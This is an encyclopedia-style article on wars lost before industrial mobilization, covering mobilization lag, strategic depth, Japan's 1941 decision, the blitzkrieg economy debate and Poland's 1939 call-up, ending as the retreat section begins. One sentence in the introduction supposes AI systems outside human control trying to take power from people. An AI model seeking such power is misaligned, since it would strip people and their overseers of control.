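# Rapid early defeats that preempted industrial mobilization in modern war

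## How a country can lose before its economy is mobilized

A rapid early defeat is the loss of a war within weeks or months, before the loser can turn its economy over to making weapons. Poland lost to Germany this way in 1939, and France in 1940. The Soviet Union and the United States also took heavy first blows in 1941, but they stayed in the war and later built more weapons than the countries that had attacked them. Historians and defence planners study these cases to learn why some countries had time to mobilize and others didn't. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because if AI systems outside human control tried to take power from people, human numbers and industry would matter only if people had time to use them.

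### Forces in being and war potential

When a war starts, most of the military force a country could eventually raise does not yet exist. The encyclopedia article *Military Power Potential* separates the capabilities a state can use at once from its ability to produce more. The first are its forces in being, the trained and equipped forces it has on the day of the attack. The second is its war potential, which is everything it could still turn into force, such as untrained men, steelworks, car plants, tax revenue and engineers. Potential adds to fighting strength only if there is time to convert it, and the article notes that before the atomic age, enemies overran many countries before they could do so. Even Germany, which chose when to start the war in Europe, made only a fifth as many munitions in 1939 as it would make in 1944.

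Mobilization of forces means calling up reservists and forming them into units, which takes days to weeks. Industrial mobilization means converting and expanding an economy for war production, which takes roughly one to three years. The mobilization lag is the time between the decision to mobilize and the arrival of usable forces or weapons. Todd Harrison (2026), in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, divides mobilization slightly differently. His "operational mobilization" deploys and sustains existing forces, while "strategic mobilization" expands spending, personnel and arms production together, so a mass draft counts as strategic.

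### How long mobilization takes

Reservists are already trained, so an army can put them into units within days or weeks if rifles and trucks are waiting in depots. New recruits need months, and weapons usually take even longer. Todd Harrison thinks perhaps the main lesson of American mobilizations from the Revolution to 1945 is that drafting people is much faster than equipping them. During the build-up for the Second World War, some American soldiers trained with sticks because there were no guns to give them.

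How quickly a country can produce weapons depends on what its factories were already making. In their history of American mobilization, Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020) at CSIS, a Washington research institute, describe how this affected rifle and tank production in the First World War. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, several of its factories were already making Enfield rifles for the British. The army adapted the design to its own ammunition, and those plants made nearly 2.3 million rifles by the end of the war. Tanks were a new product for American industry, which had finished 64 of them by the armistice, nineteen months after the declaration of war, and finished another 735 by the following March. Artillery usually took 12 to 18 months to go from a first order to production in quantity.

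The second American mobilization was better planned but still ran late. According to Hacker (2025) in *Arsenal of Democracy*, interwar planners and industrialists expected it to take 18 months, but it took several years. The country was already mobilizing as fast as it could when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, yet its forces were not fully equipped until late 1943 or early 1944. The lag also varied by product. Wanek (2026) finds in *Arsenal in Transition* that manufacturers made trucks and jeeps mostly in converted civilian plants, while munitions required entirely new plants, and aircraft, tanks and warships needed some of both.

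There is little sign that the lag has shortened since. Cancian and colleagues at CSIS calculated that American industry, working at surge rates, would take an average of 8.4 years to replace the country's stock of major weapons. This is the time to rebuild a whole inventory, so it isn't comparable with the 12 to 18 months for the first guns, but it suggests that a modern army could count on little new production in the first year of a large war.

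Until production catches up, a country fights with what it has stored. *The D to P Concept* (Scott, 1970) explains the American army's planning rule for this. D-day is the day hostilities begin, P-day is the day on which production of an item equals its consumption, and stocks have to cover the difference between the two. In Scott's example, an army uses 30 of some item in every period from D-day on. If production climbs in a straight line from zero to 30 over ten periods, the army will have used 300 and the factories will have made 150. The other 150 must be in stock when the war starts, on top of whatever is needed to fill the supply pipeline. If the factories first spend five periods retooling and make nothing before the same climb begins, the reserve doubles to 300. Items from a "hot" production line, one already running at the wartime rate, need no such reserve, while those whose plants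 have not yet been built need the largest.

The arithmetic in Scott's rule is sound, but the rule doesn't account for an enemy advance. It assumes that the depots and factories will still be in friendly hands on P-day.

### Depth, sanctuary and culmination

Whether a country has time to mobilize its economy depends partly on geography. Strategic depth is the distance between the front and the places a country must hold to keep fighting, such as its capital, its main arms plants and the railways that connect them. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The importance of strategic depth*, a country uses that space to organize a response, protect its centres of power and take steps to survive.

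Sanctuary is territory where a country can produce and train because the enemy cannot or will not strike it effectively. In most older wars, depth provided sanctuary because armies fought at the front and could not reach the economy behind it. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Adaptive depth* argues that cheap long-range drones are changing this. A factory 1,000 km behind the front still has enough depth that tanks will not reach it soon, but it may no longer be safe from drone strikes.

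Depth also weakens the attacker. An advancing army gets further from its railheads every day, leaves troops behind to guard roads and towns, and wears out its vehicles. Culmination is the point at which it no longer has the strength or supplies to continue. The idea comes from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who observed that most attacks leave the attacker with just enough strength to defend what it has gained.

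A defender that has lost much of its army by the time its economy is mobilized still has to build new units to replace those destroyed. This is called force regeneration, and it requires men, officers, weapons and a safe place to form the units.

### Harrison's two phases of the Second World War

Mark Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998) is the best-known economic account of how military skill and economic size shaped the war. It divides the war into two periods. Until the end of 1941 or some way into 1942, military skill decided events, and Germany and Japan beat richer opponents through surprise, speed and the fighting quality of their armies. From 1942 the war became one of attrition, which gave the larger side an advantage because it could replace its losses, recover from its mistakes and build up weapons. Harrison argues that the Axis powers missed their quick victory because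 their enemies in London, Moscow and Washington were more willing to fight on than they had expected, and because Allied forces managed to put off defeat for long enough.

Harrison measures economic size by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The combined GDP of the Allied great powers was 2.4 times that of the Axis in 1938. The ratio fell to 2.0 in 1941, as the Axis economies grew and French resources passed to Germany, and then rose to 2.3 in 1943 and 3.1 in 1944.

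Harrison counts the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies from 1938, three years before either was fighting Germany. His early ratios therefore describe a coalition that did not yet exist, and the Allied lead of 2.4 did not help France in May 1940. The 1938 ratio is 0.7 for Britain and France alone against Germany (with Austria), Italy and Japan. Including the empires and smaller allies raises it to 1.4.

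Even after the coalition formed, it still had to turn its GDP into weapons. The table shows the GDP ratios alongside estimates of each country's munitions output that the American economist Raymond Goldsmith published in 1946. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reprints these estimates. Output is in billions of dollars at 1944 American munitions prices.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
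|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied-to-Axis GDP ratio | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| US munitions | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| British munitions | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Soviet munitions | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| German munitions | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |

Between 1940 and 1943 the GDP ratio barely moved, while American munitions output rose about 25-fold. The economic capacity already existed, but turning it into weapons took three years. Mark Harrison's lecture slides *World War II* (2019) show American military spending rising from 2 per cent of GDP in 1940 to 11 per cent in 1941, 31 per cent in 1942 and 42 per cent in 1943. Germany had started early, and its average yearly munitions output in 1935–39 equalled that of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined.

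Mark Harrison argues in a later paper, *Why the Rich Won* (2004), that economics would have played no important part in either world war if the attackers' plans for a short campaign had worked. He dates the failure of those plans to the Battle of the Marne in 1914 and the Battle of Moscow in 1941. In his lecture slides, he places the turning point of the second war later, at Midway, El Alamein and Stalingrad in 1942. The dates are compatible because Germany lost its chance of a quick win about a year before it lost the initiative.

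The argument that economic size decided the war is weakest on the eastern front, where the land fighting was heaviest. Soviet GDP was about equal to Germany's in 1938, fell to 0.7 of it in 1942 and was still only 0.8 in 1944, so the Red Army turned the war in the east without an economic lead over Germany. Mark Harrison acknowledges this and treats the Soviet Union as an exception that needs its own explanation. Poor countries under massive attack usually collapsed. As their factories switched to weapons, they had less to sell to farmers, so farmers stopped sending food to the towns and the war economy failed for lack of food. By that precedent the Soviet economy should have collapsed in 1941. Harrison credits its survival to size, Allied aid and a state that could force the countryside to deliver food. A large GDP was therefore not strictly necessary on every front, and it was not enough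 to save a country in the opening months, but it is hard to see the Allies winning the whole war without one.

### A timing condition

Hacker tells American planners that the standing military must be able to carry on the war until industry can replace its losses. One can turn that advice into a rough test. A defender survives if its forces stay above the minimum needed to hold its core until new forces arrive faster than it is losing old ones. The core here means the places it must hold to keep fighting. What follows is an illustration in round numbers, and no historical campaign lies behind the figures. It uses six variables:

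- *F*, the initial force, in divisions (large army units of perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers)
- *l*, the loss rate, in divisions per day
- *D*, the distance from the front to the core, in km
- *v*, the attacker's speed of advance, in km per day
- *L*, the lag before new divisions start to reach the front, in days
- *r*, the rate of new formation, in divisions per day

With steady rates, the defender has *F* − *lt* divisions left on day *t*, and the attacker has *D* − *vt* km still to go. After day *L*, new units add to the defender's strength, which becomes *F* − *lt* + *r*(*t* − *L*). The minimum number of divisions the defender needs rises as the enemy gets closer, because a rearguard can delay a distant army but can't stop one at the edge of the capital. Suppose the defender needs 20 divisions while the attacker is more than 100 km from the core, and 60 once it comes closer.

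In the first case, a country has 300 km of depth and 100 divisions, and its first new divisions will reach the front on day 60. The attacker advances 15 km a day and destroys 25 divisions every ten days. By day 16 the attacker has covered 240 km and the defender is down to 60 divisions, after which it falls below the minimum. The attacker reaches the core on day 20, when the defender still has half its original army and the new divisions are 40 days away.

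If the same country has 1,000 km of depth and the first 20 days go just as badly, the attacker begins to outrun its supplies after 300 km. It slows to 10 km a day, then to 5 km a day after 700 km, and the defender's losses drop to 5 divisions every ten days. From day 60, the defender receives 15 new divisions every ten days.

| Day | Distance left to the core | Defender's divisions | Minimum needed |
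|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 km | 100 | 20 |
| 20 | 700 km | 50 | 20 |
| 60 | 300 km | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 km | 70 | 60 |

This defender survives, though at its lowest it has fewer divisions than the first country had when it lost. The attacker's slowdown matters as much as the distance. If the attacker had kept destroying 25 divisions every ten days, as it did at the start, the defender would have fallen to 20 divisions on day 32, four weeks before the first new divisions arrived. By this test, the defender would lose if the new divisions started to arrive on day 67 instead of day 60, because it would have just under 60 of them when the attacker came within 100 km.

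This calculation omits several factors, including the attacker's reinforcements, the difference between veteran and raw divisions, and the possibility that a government stops fighting while it still has an army. But it shows which kind of mobilization can help a country of a given depth. To survive, the country with 300 km of depth would have to start receiving at least 25 new divisions every ten days by day 16, and only reservists with weapons already in store could arrive that soon. Even in the deeper country, divisions arriving on day 60 would have to be equipped from depots and production lines that were running before the war. New plants would start to deliver a year or more later, provided the defender still held the land they were on.

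## Why economically weaker attackers plan short wars

The mobilization lag gives a smaller economy a chance against a larger one, provided it can finish the war before the larger one has armed. A plan to do this is a short-war strategy. The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. The attacker would lose a long war.
2. Its position relative to the enemy is getting worse, so its chances will be lower next year than they are now.
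3. A quick victory looks possible.
4. Therefore it should strike now.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a government could accept the three premises and still decide never to fight. To choose war, it must also believe that peace would be very bad for it or that war will come regardless.

The less a government values peace, the lower the chance of quick victory it will accept before attacking. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government values a quick victory at 100 and a lost long war at 0. If its chance of a quick victory is *p*, attacking is worth 100*p* on average. A government that values peace at 60 would attack only if that chance were above 60 per cent, but one that values peace at 10 would attack at 11 per cent. Falling odds also make an attack more urgent. If peace is worth 30 and the chance of a quick victory is 40 per cent this year and 20 per cent next year,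 attacking is better than peace this year but worse next year, so the government attacks now.

### When deterrence fails

The best-known general account of this choice is by the American political scientist John Mearsheimer. In *Conventional Deterrence*, an interview about his 1984 book of the same name, Mearsheimer (2018) defines conventional deterrence as persuading an adversary not to start a war because the expected costs and risks outweigh the benefits. His book argues that deterrence depends less on how many forces each side has than on whether the attacker has a strategy that it expects to work.

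The theory gives an attacker three options. A blitzkrieg aims at a quick, decisive victory, while an attrition strategy aims to win decisively by wearing the enemy down. In a limited-aims strategy, the attacker seizes some territory and then defends it. According to acTVism's *Episode 1 Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026), deterrence will fail if a state thinks a blitzkrieg would succeed. Limited aims are less attractive, according to Mearsheimer, because limited wars tend to escalate. They can still tempt a state whose enemy's main forces are far away. Gerson, a defence analyst writing about American strategy, calls this danger the fait accompli, in which an attacker wins before substantial American forces can reach the theatre.

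Germany's hesitation in the winter of 1939–40 fits the theory well. Hitler wanted to attack France soon after Poland fell, but Mearsheimer notes that his generals at first prevented it because they were not confident of success. The historian Adam Tooze, in *Germany's new form of war*, describes the army command reluctantly drafting a plan for the attack. Early in 1940 a much riskier plan that the command had previously rejected came back into consideration because it was the only one that promised a decision on the battlefield, and Germany attacked that May. Hitler had wanted the war all along and the attack came only after the plan changed, but the German army also grew and trained over the winter, so this isn't a clean test.

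The theory is less able to explain attackers who go to war without a promising plan. Mearsheimer accepts that strong enough political pressure can lead to this, and he gives Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as one of two classic cases. The concession is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If deterrence can fail whether or not a quick victory looks likely, an outside observer needs to know how desperate the attacker is as well as what its army can do.

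### Japan's decision for war

Japan's leaders had little doubt that a long war would favor the United States. Mark Harrison estimates that the American economy was 5.6 times the size of Japan's in 1941. The gap in industrial capacity was wider, and Record (2009) puts it at ten to one in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*.

Japanese planners also had good reason to think that their country's position would worsen with time. In late 1941 the Japanese navy had 70 per cent of the tonnage of the American navy, including the ships in the Atlantic. But Congress had voted for an enormous building programme in July 1940, and the planners projected that the ratio would fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. Oil was running out faster. The American embargo of summer 1941 cut off 80 per cent of the oil Japan needed, and its stocks would last 18 to 24 months in normal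 use, or less if it fought a major campaign. Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the planning board, told an imperial conference on 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilians.

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded Japan's main fleet, warned the prime minister in autumn 1940 that in a war with the United States he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year". He had no confidence in a second or third year. About two months before Pearl Harbor, he predicted a war of several years that would exhaust Japan's materials, and advised against starting it. Yet he also planned the attack. Toll recounts in *A Reluctant Enemy* that Yamamoto admitted the operation was "conceived in desperation" and hoped to decide the war on its first day. Japan lost four aircraft carriers at Midway in June 1942, six months after Pearl Harbor.

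Japan is therefore a good example of a country that expected to lose a long war and saw its chances shrinking, but not of one that expected a quick victory. The policy paper for the September conference predicted a long "war of endurance" and called it nearly impossible to expect an American surrender. Only the offensive was supposed to be short. Yamamoto wanted to put the American fleet out of action for at least six months while Japan took Southeast Asia for its oil, rubber and tin. Japan would then fortify the western Pacific and hold on until American opinion turned against the war, perhaps after Germany defeated Britain. Record finds no Japanese leader who had a practical alternative to fighting the war on American terms.

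Prime Minister Hideki Tojo was more optimistic. According to a memo reported by The Japan Times (2018), he was relieved, tipsy and convinced of victory a few hours before the attack. But Japan's leaders didn't need such confidence to choose war, because they thought so badly of the alternative. The United States wanted them to leave Indochina and China, which to them meant giving up their empire and their standing as a great power. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and so had to fight. The United States meant its embargo to make war less attractive to Japan, but in terms of the numbers above, the embargo lowered the value of peace more than the value of war.

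Two parts of the Japanese reasoning were weak even so. Japan had partly created its own deadline, since the oil embargo was a response to its decision in early July to occupy southern Indochina. Its leaders also concluded that the United States would fight even if they attacked only British and Dutch colonies. Record thinks they underestimated how hard it would have been for President Roosevelt to get Congress to declare war in that case. Roosevelt did promise the British ambassador in early December that America would join in, so the Japanese may have guessed his intentions correctly. It is much less certain that he could have carried them out, a difficulty that the attack on Pearl Harbor removed.

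### The blitzkrieg economy thesis

Germany was also fighting richer opponents. On Mark Harrison's figures, Britain and France had a combined GDP in 1938 about a quarter larger than that of Germany and Austria, even without their empires. A war of attrition therefore favoured Germany's enemies, as Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* points out. For about two decades after the war, many historians believed that Germany had designed its whole economy around this problem.

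According to the blitzkrieg economy thesis, Germany deliberately armed for a series of short wars to spare civilian consumption. The thesis dates from 1945, when economists of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a study of what Allied bombing had achieved, found that German arms output had been surprisingly low in the early years of the war, given how much more the country later made under heavy bombing. They concluded that Hitler had chosen to limit arms production. One of them, Burton Klein, developed the argument in a 1959 book, where he described a "prosperous civilian economy" in Germany at the start of the war.

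The British historian Alan Milward gave the thesis its fullest form in *The German Economy at War* (1965). Under this thesis, as Lynch and Guirao (2011) explain in *The implicit theory of historical change*, Germany would practise "armament in width", keeping a large stock of ready weapons and raising output of particular types just before each campaign. It would avoid "armament in depth", the slower and costlier work of building the capacity for a long war. Each campaign would end before the strain reached the public. Milward argued that this suited the Nazi regime politically as well as militarily, because the regime wanted to keep its support at home. Other historians added that Hitler feared a repeat of the social crisis he blamed for the defeat of 1918, and pointed to an apparent reluctance to bring women into war work.

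Milward and Klein disagreed about when Germany changed course and who deserved the credit. Klein and the survey thought Germany changed course after the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, and they gave much of the credit for higher output to the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who was also one of their main informants. Milward distrusted Speer's version. He dated the change to an order of 10 January 1942, after the first campaign in Russia had failed, and credited Speer's predecessor, Fritz Todt, with the reforms. Milward also stressed that no country had ever spent so much in peacetime on preparing for war, so Lynch and Guirao object to later summaries of his argument as "a peacetime economy at war".

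### Overy's reply and the spending figures

The British historian Richard Overy restated the case against the thesis in a 2020 chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War*. Military spending took about 19 per cent of German national income in 1938–39, compared with 3 per cent in 1914. By May 1939, 28 per cent of manufacturing workers were filling military orders. Women made up 37.3 per cent of the whole workforce, a higher share than Britain or the United States reached at any time in the war. Military spending rose from 17 billion marks in 1938–39 to 38 billion the next year and 56 billion the year after.

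Mark Harrison's book has a series by calendar year, with military spending as a percentage of national income at current prices:

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 |

The German figure for 1939 is higher than Overy's partly because it includes four months of war. Britain devoted almost the same share of income to the war as Germany in 1940 and 1941, though nobody thinks it was planning a series of short wars to protect its consumers. Germany had also made most of its increase before January 1942, when Milward thought it gave up the blitzkrieg economy. The further rise to 70 per cent means that Germany could still have devoted more to the war in 1941, but there was no sudden switch from consumption to military spending.

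Overy puts German consumption per head in 1942 at 75 per cent of its 1938 level, against 87 per cent in Britain, and describes an urban diet of mostly potatoes and bread. The size of the fall is disputed. Gordon (2008), in *Did Economics Cause World War II?*, cites an index by the historian Avraham Barkai that rose from 100 in 1936 to 108 in 1939 and returned to 100 in 1942, a drop of only about 7 per cent from the start of the war. On Barkai's numbers, the regime increased both arms and consumption until 1939, which is closer to what Klein described. Even so, living standards fell after 1939 in both series, when the short wars were supposed to be protecting them.

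The spending totals weaken Klein's case more than that of Milward, who already knew they were high. A better argument against Milward is what Germany spent the money on. Two-thirds of its industrial investment in 1939 went to war-related projects, including costly synthetic oil plants. A country that expected each war to last a few weeks would have had much less use for them. In *The Nazi Economy*, Overy argues that Hitler's lesson from 1914–18 was to prepare more systematically to win a major war. Scherner (2012), in *'Armament in depth' or 'armament in breadth'?*, reports that most scholars now reject the idea of a premeditated blitzkrieg strategy, but still disagree about how far Germany had prepared for a longer war, because the investment statistics are fragmentary.

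Germany's low output still needs explaining. In 1941 Britain made 13,200 combat aircraft and Germany 8,400, although Germany had the larger economy and was spending a similar share of it. Overy blames poor organization, including constant design changes at the request of the armed forces and an army preference for specialist firms over mass production. Tooze puts more weight on shortages of materials. He and the aviation historian Lutz Budrass also argue that productivity in the arms industry rose steadily from 1939 as managers and workers learned their jobs, and that the later surge therefore needed no great reform. Overy answers that Germany had more steel, coal, aluminium and machine tools than Britain and still made less with them. His comparison is hard to reconcile with the shortage explanation, though it doesn't show how much of the later growth came from better organization and how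 much from practice. All of these explanations account for low output without a decision to hold arms production down, so it hardly matters for the blitzkrieg economy thesis which one is right.

### Improvisation in 1940

The German officer and historian Karl-Heinz Frieser examined the attack on France and concluded that Germany's supposed military doctrine for winning short wars was mostly a later invention. According to HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, a 2006 review of his book, most German staff officers expected a repeat of the grinding war of 1914–18. The army rarely used the word "blitzkrieg" and never defined it precisely. Frieser describes the armoured thrust through the Ardennes as a gamble that substituted for the strategy Germany's political leaders had failed to supply, and he thinks a decent Allied performance should have stopped it. The victory surprised the Germans too,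 and "blitzkrieg" became the explanation afterwards.

The reviewer is not entirely persuaded. Frieser recounts a fast campaign that relied on surprise and committed everything from the outset, which the reviewer says sounds a good deal like blitzkrieg. The objection is fair as a description of the fighting, because German officers had trained in a common style of rapid, aggressive operations. But Frieser's evidence suggests that they had no plan to win a world war with it.

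Similarly, Tooze finds that German policy as a whole did not combine military planning, economics and diplomacy into a single strategy, as Milward suggested it did. In his account, the breakthrough of 1940 rested on two improvisations, the pact with Stalin and the Ardennes plan. He also argues that German rearmament set off a global arms race, so Germany, like Japan, helped create the time pressure it faced.

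Only a narrower version of Milward's thesis survives. Germany did need to win quickly, and its leaders deliberately planned a quick victory in Russia, then changed course when that campaign failed in the winter of 1941–42. Weapons and Warfare quotes Frieser's summary that the French campaign was an improvised blitzkrieg that succeeded and the Russian one a planned blitzkrieg that failed. But Germany won its early victories by mobilizing its economy before its enemies did, not by sparing its civilians the economic burden. In 1939 it was already putting 23 per cent of its income into the military, while the United States was spending 1 per cent. A weaker attacker's best chance is a head start of this kind, which lasts only until the other side catches up.

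German and Japanese leaders expected conquest to extend their lead. Mark Harrison writes that they expected to take over rich territories intact and did not expect their remaining enemies to mobilize very vigorously. If every territory had kept its 1938 income, the land each side held in 1942 would have given the Allies only 1.3 times the GDP of the Axis, but output fell wherever the Axis conquered. The French harvest halved between 1938 and 1941, according to Gordon's summary of Tooze's findings. By the end of 1941 Germany had received 78 aircraft from France and the Netherlands, while Britain had received 5,000 from the United States. An attacker could therefore win a short war this way and still be almost as badly placed for a long one as before.

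### How often the bet fails

In 1914, Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia. The plan failed at the Marne that September, and Germany lost the war four years later. Iraq attacked Iran in September 1980, while the Iranian army was still in disorder after the 1979 revolution. Iran had about three times as many people as Iraq, and Saddam Hussein expected to win within weeks. The war lasted almost eight years and ended with the border roughly where it had been.

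Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on the United States bring the number of famous failures to four. Germany's attack on France is the obvious success, though Britain fought on. One success in five cases is not a base rate, because historians remember the failures that grew into enormous wars, while successful attacks produce short wars that fewer people study. The odds also differed between cases, since the Soviet economy was close to Germany's in size while the American economy was far larger than Japan's.

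Calculating how often weaker attackers fail when they count on a quick victory would require a list of all the wars in which they did so. The Correlates of War, the standard dataset on interstate wars, records who fought, who started each war, how long it lasted and who won, but not how long the attacker expected it to last. Researchers would have to establish that from the war plans, case by case. Without that information, the evidence supports the claim that such bets often fail disastrously, but is not enough to calculate a percentage.

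The answer would also depend on whether one counted campaigns or wars. In the first twenty months of the Second World War, Germany defeated Poland, Denmark, Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France, Yugoslavia and Greece. This must have looked like an excellent record to a planner in Berlin in the spring of 1941, but most of those countries were far smaller than Germany, and none came close to the Soviet Union in area or population.

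## Poland in September 1939: attacked before its army had assembled

Poland was the first of Germany's quick victories. When the invasion began on 1 September 1939, Poland had not finished calling up and assembling its army. German tanks reached the outskirts of Warsaw a week later, and the last Polish units surrendered in the first week of October. Industrial mobilization played little part, because the campaign ended before factories could have delivered any newly ordered guns.

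### A secret call-up in stages

The Polish general staff had prepared for a sudden crisis with Plan W, a mobilization scheme that came into force in the spring of 1938 and that Czarnotta and Moszumański describe in *Przygotowania i realizacja planu mobilizacyjnego do wojny obronnej w 1939 r*. Each reservist in the more urgent units had a personal call-up card in one of six colours, kept at a police station or district office. When the staff sent a telegram, officials delivered the cards of one colour in one or more districts, and the units were ready to march 12 to 72 hours later. The state could raise most of its army this way without putting up posters. The remaining units required a publicly announced general mobilization and needed up to 12 days.

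The chief of the general staff, Stachiewicz (1979), in *Zeszyty Historyczne*, left notes that record each step in 1939:

| Date of order | Infantry divisions | Cavalry brigades |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | 4 | 1 |
| 13 August | 2 | 1 |
| 23 August | 18, and 2 incomplete | 7 |
| 27 August | 3, and 2 incomplete | 2 |
| 30 August (general mobilization) | 7, and the missing parts of 4 others | none |

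Stachiewicz thought Poland should have put all its peacetime units on a war footing in March or April. The main obstacle was money. The finance minister threatened to resign if military spending went much higher, and the commander-in-chief, Marshal Edward Rydz-Śmigły, had to choose between feeding a mobilized army and buying weapons for it. Idle troops would also lose discipline, and German spies would learn where they were going to fight. Meanwhile the French and British kept passing on dates for a German attack, and each date went by without one. From about 15 August the staff was ready to call up the whole army but put it off from day to day because France and Britain were urging Poland not to provoke Germany.

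### General mobilization, ordered twice

At one in the morning on 29 August, Stachiewicz asked Marshal Rydz-Śmigły for general mobilization. The staff expected Germany to attack within 24 hours of the announcement, but the marshal agreed. According to Czarnotta and Moszumański, the order went out between 1 and 2 p.m. The British and French ambassadors protested at once, since the British government was waiting for Hitler's reply to a diplomatic note and feared that the mobilization posters would ruin the last chance of a settlement. The Polish government withdrew the order at 4 p.m. and reissued it the next morning, and the first day of mobilization moved from 30 to 31 August.

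Zielony (2026), in *A więc… mobilizacja!*, gives 31 August as the original starting date of mobilization. But a photograph in the article shows a poster with two dark stamps covering an earlier date, which supports the version in which the date was changed.

A day or two before the protest, Britain had warned Poland to expect an attack on 3 or 4 September. Stachiewicz asked the head of the British military mission how this fitted with the request to wait, and was told that intelligence reports were often wrong. According to the British government's account, printed in Wairarapa Times-Age's *Poland's Forces* (1939), London changed its position later on 29 August. After receiving a summary of Hitler's reply, it told Poland that it could not take responsibility for advising against any measure Poland considered necessary. If that account is right, the British objection lasted only a few hours,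 but it still delayed Poland by a day.

It is less clear how much that day mattered. Czarnotta and Moszumański describe enormous complications at every level and a slower mobilization, but Stachiewicz thought the damage was small. The railways were full of units from the earlier call-ups until the morning of 3 September, so divisions from the general mobilization would have had to wait for trains anyway. They lost a day of training together, and some supporting units that travelled on foot arrived a day late. Stachiewicz's estimate is more credible because it partly excuses the allies, whom he blamed for a great deal.

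### How much of the army was ready

Published figures for Polish readiness on 1 September range from 45 to 75 per cent, mainly because they measure different things. Zielony reports that about 75 per cent of the units intended for the first line were ready to fight. The mobilization of the land forces as a whole was about 66 per cent complete, and their concentration, the movement of formed units to their assigned areas, was only about 45 per cent complete.

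The Polish army planned to field 37 infantry divisions, or 39 on some counts. Stachiewicz lists 27 of them, about 70 per cent, as fully mobilized on 1 September, but only 20 of those were in position. The other seven were on trains, unloading or marching to the front. A footnote by his son, who edited the notes, puts 75 per cent of the army "in place", but this seems to be the share that had mobilized.

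The first line was much more fully deployed than the reserves. Czarnotta and Moszumański cite an estimate that all 15 first-line divisions had deployed, while only 2 of the 16 in the commander-in-chief's reserve had reached their areas. Many never arrived as complete units. By Stachiewicz's count, 28 divisions assembled fully before they fought and 11 went into battle piecemeal.

The German army's operation order of June 1939, which the US Army history containing *The Polish State and the Armed Forces* summarizes, aimed to stop Polish reserves from mobilizing or concentrating. Bombing disrupted the call-up little, since the Poles had spread it across many garrisons and villages, but it disrupted the railways much more. Trains still carried out about 80 per cent of the planned troop movements, but often late, and by then the front had moved so far that the staff had to change where they unloaded.

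### The Prusy army

The largest reserve was the Prusy army, which was to assemble south-west of Warsaw, behind the armies defending Łódź and Kraków. On 1 September, two of its infantry divisions, the 19th and 29th, and a cavalry brigade were getting off their trains. The first trains carrying the 12th division were only starting to arrive, under air attack. The 3rd, the 39th and part of the 36th were still forming in their home garrisons. The staff had already promised the 44th to another army and sent the 13th to fill the gap. The 13th had been waiting in the north in case Germany seized the port of Danzig.

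On 2 September German tanks drove past Częstochowa into the gap between the Łódź and Kraków armies. The Polish reserve, the Prusy army, could have struck them there if it had been complete. Rydz-Śmigły ordered its 19th, 29th and 13th divisions and its cavalry to gather near Piotrków, about 130 km from Warsaw, while the 13th was still unloading. The army then fought as two separate groups. German armour broke the 19th Division near Piotrków on 5 and 6 September and captured its commander, and the southern group was defeated around Iłża a few days later.

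The timing condition in the first section requires a defender to hold its core until new forces arrive. The Polish staff expected units from the general mobilization to start reaching the front on 4 September and the whole army to be in place by 10 September. The Germans were at the edge of Warsaw on 8 September, after advancing about 200 km.

### Why the army stood at the frontier

Poland bordered Germany to the west and German East Prussia to the north. In March 1939 Germany also gained control of Slovakia, to the south. Most of the country is flat. *The Polish State and the Armed Forces* finds no good natural defence line apart from the Carpathian mountains in the south and the Narew, Vistula and San rivers, which cross the middle of the country from north to south. The rivers were low after a dry summer.

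An army behind those rivers would have had a shorter front and more time to assemble, but it would have given up most of the economy. Poland's mines and heavy industry were concentrated in the south-west, close to the German border, and much of its food came from the area around Poznań and from the Corridor, the strip of Polish territory leading to the Baltic. *The German Campaign in Poland* (1942), a US War Department digest, estimates that an immediate withdrawal would have surrendered two-thirds of the country's fuel and mineral resources.

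The Central Industrial District was meant to solve this problem. The government was moving industry into an area of about 65,000 square km between Warsaw and the Slovak frontier, equally far from Germany and the Soviet Union. The project was far from complete in 1939, and German control of Slovakia had made the district's southern edge a front line. Poland also could not evacuate its existing plants, because they had to keep producing during the months of tension, and once war was close the army needed the trains.

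Poland also had political reasons for a forward defence. Abandoning the west without a fight would have severely damaged morale, and the government feared that Germany might seize only Danzig or the Corridor and then stop, and that Britain and France would be tempted to accept the result. This fear was reasonable, since German documents later revealed a separate plan for taking Danzig alone. For these reasons, Rydz-Śmigły stationed two divisions in the exposed northern part of the Corridor, though he called this an operational absurdity that politics had forced on him. He ordered them out on 31 August, but the 27th Division set off a day late and German tanks cut across its route.

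Mobilization also kept the army in the west, where many of its reservists and depots were. When the commander of the Kraków army asked to retreat on 2 September, Rydz-Śmigły tried to delay him, partly because each extra day would let more units behind the front finish forming. He agreed to the retreat that evening.

The American history calls the deployment militarily faulty, and it did leave whole armies open to encirclement. A line behind the Vistula would probably have saved more divisions in the first week. It is less clear how long they could have kept fighting, because even with all its industry Poland could not produce ammunition and fuel as fast as its army used them, so either deployment depended on outside help.

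### The retreat towards Romania

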